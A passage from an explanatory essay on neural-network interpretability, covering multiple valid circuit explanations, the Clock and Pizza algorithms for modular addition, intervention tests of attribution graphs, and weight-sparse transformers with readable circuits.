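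They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interventions to look for them in the network. They found both, and 159 ways of matching the algorithms' steps to the network's neurons passed the test perfectly.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, so a language model, which has many tasks, may leave less room for rival explanations. Nobody can count all the circuits in a model that large. But in a network larger than those small ones, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

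A stricter test would probably rule out many of the XOR circuits. Méloux and colleagues ran each one by itself, without checking whether the parts they had removed affected the full network. They also consider the reply that rival explanations are harmless if they all predict what the network will do. This is reasonable as long as the predictions agree, but in the payroll network, a circuit based on department numbers and one based on rates of pay would make different predictions about the park keepers.

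A network may also use several mechanisms for what people regard as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for different versions of the same task can share few connections, and that a circuit found for one version may not reproduce the model's behaviour on another. A diagram of how a network handles one street cleaner's payslip might therefore be a poor guide to how it handles another's.

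### The Clock and the Pizza

Researchers had already met a related problem in small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Lindsey and colleagues recount the history. Liu and colleagues discovered that such networks arrange the numbers in a circle. Neel Nanda and colleagues then proposed an algorithm, later called the Clock, that treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. It can do this with multiplication and subtraction, because

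cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

and a similar formula gives the sine.

Zhong and colleagues later proposed a different algorithm, the Pizza, for some networks. It starts from the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. The midpoint of 5 and 9 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on the clock. This does not work for 3 and 9, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. A network can handle such pairs by also using circles on which the numbers are in a different order or spacing.

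Both algorithms place the numbers on circles and give the right answer, so someone who knew only the Clock could easily mistake a Pizza network for another Clock. The Clock is still correct for the networks that use it, but Zhong and colleagues' discovery means that a stranger should not assume a published diagram applies to every network trained on the same task. She could look for the difference by testing pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other on one of the circles.

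Researchers have not yet agreed on how large language models add. One group found evidence that the models arrange numbers in a helix and use trigonometry, much as in the Clock algorithm. Attribution graphs show something more like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of digits. The joint report suggests that transcoders may "shatter" shapes such as the helix into separate features. If so, someone who didn't make the graph could read it correctly and still miss the algorithm.

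### Checking a diagram without asking its authors

The reason for the street cleaners' rounding lay outside the payroll program, but a circuit diagram describes the network itself, which can still be tested. If an arrow runs from Texas to Austin, anyone with the model's weights and suitable software can suppress the Texas features and see whether "Austin" becomes less likely, without help from the person who drew the arrow.

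Such tests are less detailed than the diagrams they check. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the layers where the effect was largest. Their predictions were reasonably accurate a few layers later but much less accurate many layers later. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have made it answer 92, but it answered 91.

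Intervening on a graph's features also cannot reveal what the graph leaves out. When Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that it chose B because B was marked as the correct answer. Identifying 1945 as correct depended on attention, which these graphs do not explain. Neuronpedia (2026) now offers a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that traces attention as well.

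Another approach is to train networks whose circuits are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then removed parts of each model until they had the smallest circuit that could still do a given task. Averaged over 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

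In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, one of the units that move information between words, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The whole diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

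Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. Two opening brackets would give an average of 0.2 among 10 symbols but only 0.02 among 100. A reader who knows this can predict that the model will close a long enough nested list with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues tested this and found that it did, and that ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

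This is the best evidence that a circuit diagram can convey part of a theory. Gao and colleagues made the prediction themselves, but someone without their experience could repeat it from the description. They have released the models and circuits, so outsiders can look for further failures, and Neuronpedia provides a viewer for one of the models. If people who had no contact with the researchers could regularly predict new failures this way, that would be substantial evidence against the strong form of Naur's claim, at least for how a network works internally.

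But these circuits are exceptionally simple. Gao and colleagues explained three by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The simplified diagram of the bracket circuit omits nearly all of the 283 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have linked sparse models to ordinary ones only in early experiments, where changing a readable part of the sparse model produced a similar change in the ordinary one.

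A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. Even so, somebody would have to combine thousands of these explanations to understand a complicated behaviour.

Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". That resembles the strong form of Naur's claim, but Naur thought that a program's authors had a theory they could not put into words. If a network's workings have no simple description, the analysts who draw its circuits may not even have a theory of it.
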